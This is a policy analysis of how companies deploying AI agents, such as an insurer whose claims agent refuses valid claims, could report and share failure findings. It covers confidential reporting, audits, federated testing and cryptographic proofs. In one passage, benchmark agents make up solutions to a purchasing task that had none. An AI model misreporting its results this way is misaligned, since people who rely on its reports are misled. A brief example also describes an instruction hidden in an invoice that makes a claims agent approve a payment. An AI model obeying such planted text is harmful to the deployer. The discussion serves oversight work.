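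The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Staff at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System remove names before they share a report, and the FAA's own rules forbid it to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

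Pilots who report also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still put the violation on record, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence. To qualify, the pilot must have reported to NASA within ten days, the violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have a clean record for the previous five years. NASA sends back a date-stamped strip from the report form, which the pilot can use to prove the report was made.

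The system has received more than two million reports. Its main lesson for AI is that people will describe their own mistakes in large numbers if the recipient can't punish them and reporting is safer for them than staying silent. State insurance departments can penalise insurers, so they would be poor collectors of reports about insurers' AI failures.

### Finding a dangerous drug without counting patients

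Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to national drug regulators. A regulator can check whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. It can't tell from the reports how often the drug causes harm, because they don't include the people who took it without trouble.

Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis set out this method in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports* (2001). One of their examples was rifabutin, an antibiotic, and uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye. The British database held 55 reports about rifabutin, and 41 of them (74.5%) mentioned uveitis. Of the 592,712 reports about all other drugs, 754 (0.127%) did. The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second:

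(41 / 55) ÷ (754 / 592,712) ≈ 586

Uveitis was 586 times as common in reports about rifabutin as in reports about other drugs. The suggested criteria for investigating were a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a value of at least 4 on a chi-squared test, which checks whether the gap could easily be due to chance.

The method can work even when most reports are missing. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%. If doctors had reported all of rifabutin's side effects twice as often, the database would have held 82 cases of uveitis in 110 reports instead of 41 in 55, and the ratio would have been the same. But if a news story had prompted them to report only the eye problems, the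 ratio would have risen without any change in the drug.

An AI collector could use the same method to compare claims agents without knowing how many letters each one had drafted. But the method can't detect a fault that every agent shares. If missed endorsements made up 10% of the reports about every agent, the ratio for each would be 1, however many customers had lost money. Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes, so analysts would also need to read the reports and watch the raw numbers. Deployers can help by reporting how many cases the failure could have occurred in, which doctors usually can't do for a drug.

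### What doesn't carry over to AI

Pilots who report mistakes protect their own licences, but the insurer's tester has no such licence. The insurer faces the legal risk and decides whether to report. It mainly fears lawsuits from customers, and even the FAA's immunity doesn't stop passengers from suing. An employee could report without the insurer's approval, but that might break a confidentiality agreement. A collector of AI reports therefore has to decide whether to accept them from individuals, and lawmakers have to decide whether any legal protection for reporters covers those individuals.

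Unlike rifabutin, which is the same chemical in every hospital and every year, an AI agent can change overnight when its vendor updates the model, and two insurers can give the same agent different instructions. Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. A collector that treated each insurer's set-up as a separate product would rarely have enough reports on any one of them to see a pattern. But if it grouped reports only by the underlying model, it could miss a fault that one vendor had introduced. The form should therefore record the model, the vendor's software and the connected tools separately, so that analysts can group reports by each.

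Drug regulators also share a medical dictionary, so "uveitis" means much the same in reports from different countries. AI has no agreed list of failures, and Pustozerova and colleagues found no reporting standard for security incidents involving agents. Without one, reports may leave out the most important facts. Jessica Handley and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), read 429 safety reports about medical devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 cases, but 148 reports contained too little information to tell.

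### Flaw reports and a coordination centre

A flaw report is a structured description of a reproducible weakness in an AI system, sent to those who can fix it. *Position* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for such reports, protection for the researchers who file them and better ways to get the reports to everyone affected. Its 34 authors include specialists in software security, law and machine learning.

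On the form that Longpre and Appel describe in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the reporter would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and list any policies it violates. For bad outputs, the reporter should also say how often they appear in response to relevant requests. The insurer's figure of 6 in 30 would meet this requirement.

A Disclosure Coordination Center would then pass the report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies that could act on it. The public would see it after a delay, to allow time for repairs. A central body helps because a flaw in one system often exists in similar ones, and whoever reports it can't be expected to know which companies have built products on the same model. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center has long done similar work for ordinary software flaws.

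The insurer could use this process, but its legal protections were designed for independent researchers. Developers would promise not to take legal action against people who test their products in good faith and follow the published rules. This promise might help if the insurer's contract restricted testing, but it wouldn't stop a customer from using the report in a lawsuit over a refused claim.

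### The federal channels

According to Hoefer, the voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 creates channels for sharing AI control incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Deployers may be able to use these channels, but not for ordinary mistakes such as the insurer's six drafts. In November, NIST listed sharing incident information as an area for future work, so the arrangements are still developing.

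The White House's AI task force is also considering how to get more companies to report. On 12 November it discussed ways for operators of critical infrastructure to share information about vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Critical infrastructure includes banking, so some deployers could benefit, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) says the task force had not adopted any new protection. Aviation keeps incident reporting and law enforcement in separate agencies. The task force has a subcommittee for each, so a bank's lawyers would want to know what information the two subcommittees share.

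A separate group, announced in July, brings together AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). None of these federal efforts has a known public count of reports from deployers.

### Sharing among the largest developers

The Frontier Model Forum runs the best-known exchange between AI companies. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Participation is voluntary, and all six signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the Forum had spent the previous year working with the firms' experts and lawyers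 to define what they would share.

The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives as one example of a vulnerability jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. A wrongly refused insurance claim would not fit these categories well, and an ordinary insurer can't join anyway. It could only tell its vendor, and the other members would find out only if the vendor told the laboratory and the laboratory then told them.

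The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the Forum describes the exchanges only in general terms. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer legal protections and says that sharing can also happen across sectors, which could eventually give deployers a way to take part.

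### Sector centres for cybersecurity

Banks and insurers can already join FS-ISAC, where financial firms have exchanged warnings about cyberattacks since 1999. Health-ISAC does the same for hospitals. Members label information by who may receive it, from "red" (named recipients only) to "clear" (anyone).

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits over sharing "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other or the government. Companies must first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. If a claimant hid an instruction in an invoice that made the insurer's agent approve a payment, the insurer could probably share the trick under the Act, because it is an attack on the system. A missed endorsement involves no attacker, so the Act probably wouldn't cover it.

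The protection may also end soon, because the Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. It already lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035. A company deciding whether to report today can't be sure that later reports will have the same protection.

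### Patient safety organisations

US hospitals have a better option under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. They can send accounts of errors and near misses, including AI failures, to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies the accounts and advises on prevention. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals report AI safety events confidentially to independent bodies such as patient safety organisations.

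The law generally keeps a report prepared for a patient safety organisation, and the analysis in it, out of lawsuits. It doesn't protect the patient's medical record or other original documents. An injured patient can therefore still use the records to prove what happened, while the hospital can discuss the cause candidly. An AI reporting law could offer insurers and banks the same arrangement, although courts have sometimes disagreed about which hospital documents are protected.

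A federal database publishes combined figures from patient safety organisations, but there is no known national count of the AI failures they have received.

| Channel | Can deployers report? | Protection | AI reports received | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure Coordination Center, proposed in 2025 | Yes | Developers promise not to act against good-faith testers | No known count | Reports after a delay, if built as proposed |
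| Federal incident channels | Possibly, for control incidents and near misses | No new protection adopted by mid-November 2026 | No known count | The guidance, but no known summary of reports |
| Frontier Model Forum | Only its six members | Full terms not public | No known count | General descriptions |
| Sector cybersecurity centres | Yes, as members | 2015 Act, for cyber threats | No known count | Some alerts and guidance |
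| Patient safety organisations | Healthcare providers only | Reports and analysis mostly kept out of lawsuits | No known national count | Combined figures on patient safety |

### Does confidentiality create a closed club?

Critics can fairly object that confidential sharing spreads knowledge from one company to a small group of companies but no further. An insurer that belonged to the group would learn to check endorsements, but its policyholders would not learn that an agent might have misread their claims. Small deployers could also miss out if they can't afford the membership fee or the staff to read the warnings, and small hospitals are already among the least likely to test their AI.

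A contributor to *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion, notes that the Forum's full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how it will be enforced. But the same contributor thinks laboratories might approve sharing sensitive safety research with each other when they would not approve publishing it, because sharing carries less risk to their reputations.

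The insurer might make the same choice. If it would otherwise tell nobody except its vendor, a warning to other insurers is a clear gain, even if the public hears nothing. The objection is stronger when a finding would otherwise have become public. Michigan's researchers published their results on the Epic sepsis model, and other hospitals could use them. If Michigan had sent those results only to a confidential collector, researchers elsewhere would not have seen them. Nobody seems to have measured how often confidential channels replace publication.

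A collector can reduce the loss by publishing warnings and combined figures. NASA puts reports in a public database after removing the names of pilots and airlines. The US drug regulator publishes side-effect reports that name the drug but not the patient. An AI collector would do better to follow the drug regulator, because a hospital choosing between two tools needs to know which one the reports are about.

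If the collector names products, popular ones may look worse simply because more use leads to more reports, so it should publish figures on use alongside the reports wherever it can get them. Naming a product with only a few customers may also expose the one that reported the fault. The collector could wait to name the product until several deployers had reported the same fault, and meanwhile issue a general warning such as "some claims agents overlook endorsements". If the fault could kill someone, the collector should name the product at once and accept the risk to the reporter's anonymity.

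The collector should also publish how many reports it receives, how many warnings it sends and how long each warning takes. These figures wouldn't identify any reporter, and without them outsiders can't distinguish a collector that prevents accidents from one that nobody uses.

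## Sharing results without handing over the data

A collector that receives only written accounts has to trust each deployer's description of what went wrong. Results that outsiders could compare, rerun or check would be more useful, but the evidence behind them usually contains customers' files. Researchers have developed several ways for deployers to share the results while keeping the files to themselves.

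### A common format for results

Even public results for the same model on the same test can be hard to combine. The language model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 in one run of MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, and 48.8 in another, because the testers used different software to run the benchmark. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and proposes a standard record for test results.

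Each record covers who produced the result, which model they tested, what settings they used and how the model scored. It can also include the individual questions and answers. By May 2026 the project's public database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

A deployer could contribute without revealing its test cases, because individual cases are optional and the format has a category for private data. The hypothetical insurer's record might look like this:

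| Part of the record | The insurer's entry | Can the insurer share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | A home insurer, submitting its own result | Yes, under a code or through a collector |
| System | The vendor's claims agent, its version and the underlying model | Yes, if the contract allows it |
| Date | The month of the test | Yes |
| Test data | 400 closed claims, 30 with a relevant endorsement | The counts, but not the files |
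| Measure | Share of claims with a relevant endorsement that the agent wrongly refused (lower is better) | Yes |
| Score | 6 of 30, or 20%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 37% | Yes |
| Settings | Model settings, connected tools and the agent's instructions | Settings and tools, but probably not the instructions |
| Fault | The agent ignored an endorsement that removed an exclusion | Yes |
| Individual cases | Claim files, agreed answers and the agent's drafts | No |

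The most useful entry is the 6 of 30, because a collector can add other insurers' counts to it. On average across the 31 reporting formats in the database, only 30% of results give the number of cases behind the score. Batzner and colleagues kept the list of compulsory fields short so they could include old results with missing details. A database of deployers' tests would need to make the count compulsory, or many of its entries would be percentages that nobody could combine.

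Deployers do not seem to be contributing results yet. None of the 27 sources listed in the paper is a hospital, bank or insurer, and 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers.

The database's rule on corrections may also put deployers off. Contributors can mark a record as withdrawn, but the maintainers keep it so that other people's analyses remain reproducible. This is sensible for benchmark scores, but an insurer that had uploaded a customer's name by mistake would want the record deleted. The format also doesn't prevent a deployer from submitting only its good results.

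### Turning a company's task into a shared test

A deployer can help researchers build a test that other people can run, instead of publishing its own score. Lu and colleagues built such a test with seven companies, one of which supplied the hiring task described earlier.

They looked for partners that had real tasks and expert staff and were willing to share anonymised data. They then spent about a month with each company, meeting at least once a week, to find out what the work involved. One clinical data company said it needed Word documents converted into a structured file format. In the meetings, they learned that this took four steps, from identifying the phases of a trial to checking the rules that each form had to follow.

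Next, the company put its task into a standard package containing the instructions, the input files and a scoring program. The researchers and the company tried AI agents on the task and revised it, usually three or four times. Some companies raised their standards during the project because the agents had improved.

The companies' experts supplied or checked the right answers, which sometimes came from real decisions. In the hiring task, for example, the right answers were the candidates the firm had chosen to interview. This keeps the test realistic, but it rewards an agent for repeating any bias in the original decisions.

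The finished benchmark has 94 tasks. The researchers tested 14 combinations of a model and an agent product, and the best scored 64.41 out of 100. Newer models have since overtaken all of those tested, so the scores are out of date, but the differences between products will probably last longer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 in Claude Code but 53.45 in Codex, so a deployer can't rely on a test of the model alone.

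The smaller differences may be noise. The researchers ran the best combination three times and reported a 95% confidence interval of 62.58 to 66.24, but this covers only one standard deviation either side of the average. A standard calculation for three runs gives roughly 60 to 69, which includes the same model's scores in Cursor (61.85) and GitHub Copilot (61.31), though not its score in Codex.

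One failure particularly relevant to deployers occurred when a purchasing task had no solution. In most of their answers, the agents made one up instead of saying there was none. A company that saw this once in its own work could have dismissed it as a fluke, but other companies can now check for it.

The insurer could share its finding in the same way. Its experts could invent 50 policies with endorsements that remove an exclusion, and 50 claims that the agent should accept. No customer's details would leave the firm, and any other insurer could run the test. But invented files tend to be tidier than real ones, which may include bad scans and contradictory letters. The agent's failure rate on the test would also depend on how difficult the experts had made the cases, so it would not measure how often the agent fails on real claims.

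Companies can still choose which tasks to offer. Lu and colleagues found that their partners were cautious about sharing scoring criteria that contained competitive knowledge. But once a test is available, a vendor can't easily hide a bad score, because its customers can run the test themselves.

A shared test can also leak into the training data of the models it tests. Truong and colleagues describe benchmarks that avoid this by generating new questions from templates. A program could change the names, dates, exclusions and order of the documents in the insurer's test each time. Brundage and colleagues recommend that developers promise not to keep or train on test questions without permission. They also suggest hiding unusual marker text among the questions, because a model that can later reproduce the marker has probably trained on them.

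### Sending the test to the data

Federated evaluation tests a model where the data is already stored, so the data doesn't have to be moved. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (2023), by Karargyris, Umeton, Sheller and colleagues, describes an open platform that tests medical AI this way. A committee decides how hospitals should prepare their data and how to score the models' answers. Each hospital prepares and registers its own data, runs the models on its own computers, and sends back only the scores.

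Organisers of a 2022 competition used MedPerf to test 41 models that outline brain tumours on scans, at 32 institutions on six continents. According to *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms with the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge* (Zenk and colleagues, 2025), the models worked well on average, but their worst results revealed failures on particular kinds of data, which a test at a single hospital could easily have missed.

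A hospital checks its results before it sends them, so it could hold back an embarrassing one. But the organisers know which hospitals have registered data, so they would notice a missing result.

MedPerf sends the model to the hospital, which a developer that rents out its model would probably not allow. The insurer's agent already sends claim files to the laboratory's servers in daily use, so a collector would only need to send the insurer a scoring program and rules for choosing claims. The insurer's experts would still have to agree on the right answers, which is likely to be most of the work.

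Rival insurers may not want even the collector to see their individual counts. Secure aggregation reveals only the total. Suppose three insurers have found 6, 2 and 9 failures. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number. One insurer in the pair adds it to its count, and the other subtracts it. If the first and second insurers agree on 50, the first and third on 20, and the second and third on 35, they send the collector 76, −13 and −46. The random numbers cancel out, so the collector gets the total of 17 without learning any insurer's count. If the insurers add up their relevant claims in the same way and get 100, the combined failure rate is 17%.

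The Boston Women's Workforce Council has used a similar technique to calculate local pay gaps from the payrolls of more than 100 employers. A serious drawback of using it for AI failures is that the collector can't see whether one insurer had all 17 failures, and so can't distinguish a fault in a shared model from one badly configured system. The collector also can't tell whether an insurer that reported zero failures was telling the truth.

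Competition law limits what rivals can exchange, because shared information could help them coordinate, for example on prices. Failure rates for a vendor's product seem fairly safe to share, since they contain no information about an insurer's prices. The insurers would take a greater risk if they discussed which claims they planned to refuse, or agreed not to buy from a vendor. A US law partly exempts state-regulated insurance from these limits, but the exemption doesn't cover boycotts, and hospitals and banks have no equivalent.

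Older guidance from the US competition agencies suggests a cautious way to share results. For healthcare, the agencies said they would not normally challenge an exchange of price or wage data if a third party ran it and the data were more than three months old. Each figure also had to combine data from at least five providers, with none supplying more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, so it no longer offers any assurance. A collector that followed it would have to delay its figures by more than three months, which is a long time if an agent is making dangerous mistakes. It could avoid the delay by sending an urgent warning that describes the fault but leaves out figures from individual firms.

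### Proving that a test took place

A secure enclave could help convince outsiders that the insurer ran the test it describes. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't easily see or change what happens inside. The insurer would load its claims and a scoring program that the collector had approved. The enclave would return the score with a digitally signed statement identifying the program. If the program also recorded a digital fingerprint of the claims, the insurer couldn't later swap them for easier ones without anyone noticing.

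*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found that enclaves slowed most typical requests to language models by less than 7%. Experience with enclaves in real evaluations is limited. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it used only small systems that were not in live use. The signed statement covers only what happens inside the enclave. If the agent's model runs on the laboratory's ordinary servers, the statement can't prove which model wrote the drafts.

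The owner of a machine may also be able to cheat. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto, Berrios and colleagues used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from enclaves on modern Intel and AMD processors. Someone with such keys could forge a signed statement. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so the insurer's result would be more credible if the enclave ran in another company's data centre.

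A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a calculation gave a stated result. Anyone can check it without seeing all the inputs, and it needs no special processor. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto, Jain and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to show that a model with secret parameters had reached a stated score on public questions. The insurer would also have to keep the questions secret.

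These proofs take a lot of computing. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the insurer's 400 results would take about 100 hours, even if the agent used the model only once per claim. Methods have probably improved since then, but leading models are much larger.

An enclave or a mathematical proof can show that a test took place, but not that it was a good test. If the insurer chose claims with hardly any endorsements, or its experts agreed on the wrong answers, the proof would still be valid. The insurer could also test ten sets of claims and publish only the best result, with a valid proof.

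### Auditors who can see the evidence

An auditor can judge whether the claims were a fair sample, because the auditor is allowed to look at them. Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced models, based on information that those companies don't publish. Their four assurance levels tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
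|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system for a few weeks or months, relying heavily on the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Spend months examining records, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's own tests | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Monitor the whole company for years, with full access | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
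| 4 | Verify continuously, on the assumption that the company may be trying to deceive them | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are rough, and in January 2026 the two highest levels were not yet practical. Many of the proposal's 48 authors work for organisations that could gain business or influence from it, including the testing groups METR and Apollo Research. This potential gain is a reason to want evidence from pilot audits, though it doesn't undermine the argument.

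For sharing private findings, the biggest improvement comes at level 2, where auditors can repeat a sample of the company's tests to discover whether it reported only the favourable ones. The paper suggests further checks for the highest levels, such as picking records at random from the company's logs and protecting employees who report concealment. If a company had left 5% of its test runs out of its report, an auditor who picked 60 runs at random from the complete log would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the omitted runs. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

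These checks can be trusted only as far as the auditor is independent. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should not depend on the result, but they consider this insufficient because an auditor may still hope the client will hire it again. They want lead auditors to own no shares in the company, and staff to wait before moving between an auditor and its clients. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit.

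The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary or an edited version with the scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. The paper's example of a level 1 conclusion is that auditors found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, which is useful but doesn't give a failure rate. An auditor of the insurer's agent could publish the 6 of 30 result without revealing anything about a customer.

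The proposal leaves out companies that only deploy AI, though it says high-risk uses will need their own assessments. Few deployers could afford even a level 1 audit. If 50 insurers used the same claims agent, they could share one audit of the vendor for $6,000 to $12,000 each. But that audit would not cover how each insurer had set up the agent, so each would also need a smaller local check. An auditor could randomly choose 100 closed claims with endorsements from the insurer's records, watch the agent process them and report the number of errors. State insurance examiners could ask for such a check without waiting for a new auditing profession.

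An auditor that worked for several insurers might also notice the same fault at each. Its clients would worry that it could reveal their secrets to competitors, so their contracts would need to specify which findings the auditor may share and in what form.

### Developers and liability insurers as collectors

The model's developer is an obvious place to pool findings, because hundreds of deployers may use the same model. The insurer could send the developer its six drafts as a flaw report, and the developer could look for similar reports from other customers. Unlike any other collector, the developer can also investigate the cause and repair the model.

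But the developer usually can't calculate a failure rate. Even where business contracts let it keep and count the insurer's requests, it doesn't know which policies had a relevant endorsement.

The developer also has an obvious reason to publish as little as possible about its model's failures. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on AI companies' safety teams to narrow their work or approve a release too early. If the developer trains its next model on the reported failures, it may fix the general fault or only those particular cases, which gives the insurer another reason to hold back some test claims.

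A company that sells liability insurance to deployers pays when a deployer's customer sues over an AI system's mistake and wins, so it loses money if it misjudges how often such mistakes happen. It can make testing a condition of cover and compare the results from hospitals, banks and insurers. The liability insurer may refuse to pay if a deployer hid a known fault when it applied for cover, which gives deployers a stronger reason to be honest than any of the voluntary schemes does.

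The liability insurer would still have incomplete information. If the claims agent wrongly refuses a customer who never finds out, nobody sues, so the liability insurer loses nothing and has little reason to count that failure. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude harm caused by AI from their policies.

Cyber insurance also suggests that these companies learn less than one might expect. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed insurers, lawyers and data breach investigators. They found that lawyers often discourage investigators from writing full reports, because the reports could be used in court. Insurers therefore know less about which precautions work.

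A liability insurer would probably publish little of what it learned about AI failures, because that knowledge helps it set prices more accurately than its rivals. Regulators could require it to publish failure rates pooled across many deployers. Without such a rule, outsiders would have to guess what it knows from its prices and policy conditions.

### Which methods reveal failure rates

| Method | Does it reveal failure rates? | Does it resist selective sharing? |
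|---|---|---|
| Common format | Yes, if the number of relevant cases is compulsory | No |
| Shared test | Only for the test's own cases | Partly, because others can run it, but companies choose which tasks to offer |
| Federated evaluation | Yes, for the deployers that take part | Partly, because organisers can spot missing results, but deployers may choose the cases |
| Enclave or mathematical proof | Yes, for the cases tested | No, unless the deployer commits to the cases in advance |
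| Independent audit | Yes, if auditors publish counts | Yes, if auditors choose the cases and can see all the test runs |
| Developer as collector | Rarely | No, because the developer decides what to publish |
| Liability insurer as collector | Mainly for failures that lead to lawsuits | Partly, because hiding a fault can cost a deployer its cover, but the public may see nothing |

An audit is the strongest of these methods, but also the most expensive for the deployer. Registering tests in advance would cost less and also make selective sharing harder. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register the questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. The insurer could do the same by telling the collector that it was about to test a particular version of the agent on 400 claims chosen at random from the previous year. If no result followed, the collector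 would know that one was missing.

Medicine has tried this on a large scale. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them and later report the results. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41% of them within the one-year deadline and 64% by the time of the study. Because the trials were registered, the researchers could count the missing results and name the sponsors responsible.

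An AI test is easier to hide than a clinical trial, because it needs no patients and may take only an afternoon. An insurer could try the agent informally and register the test only once it expected a good result. To prevent this, the collector could choose the claims after the insurer registers, or require the insurer to use claims that had not closed by the day it registered.
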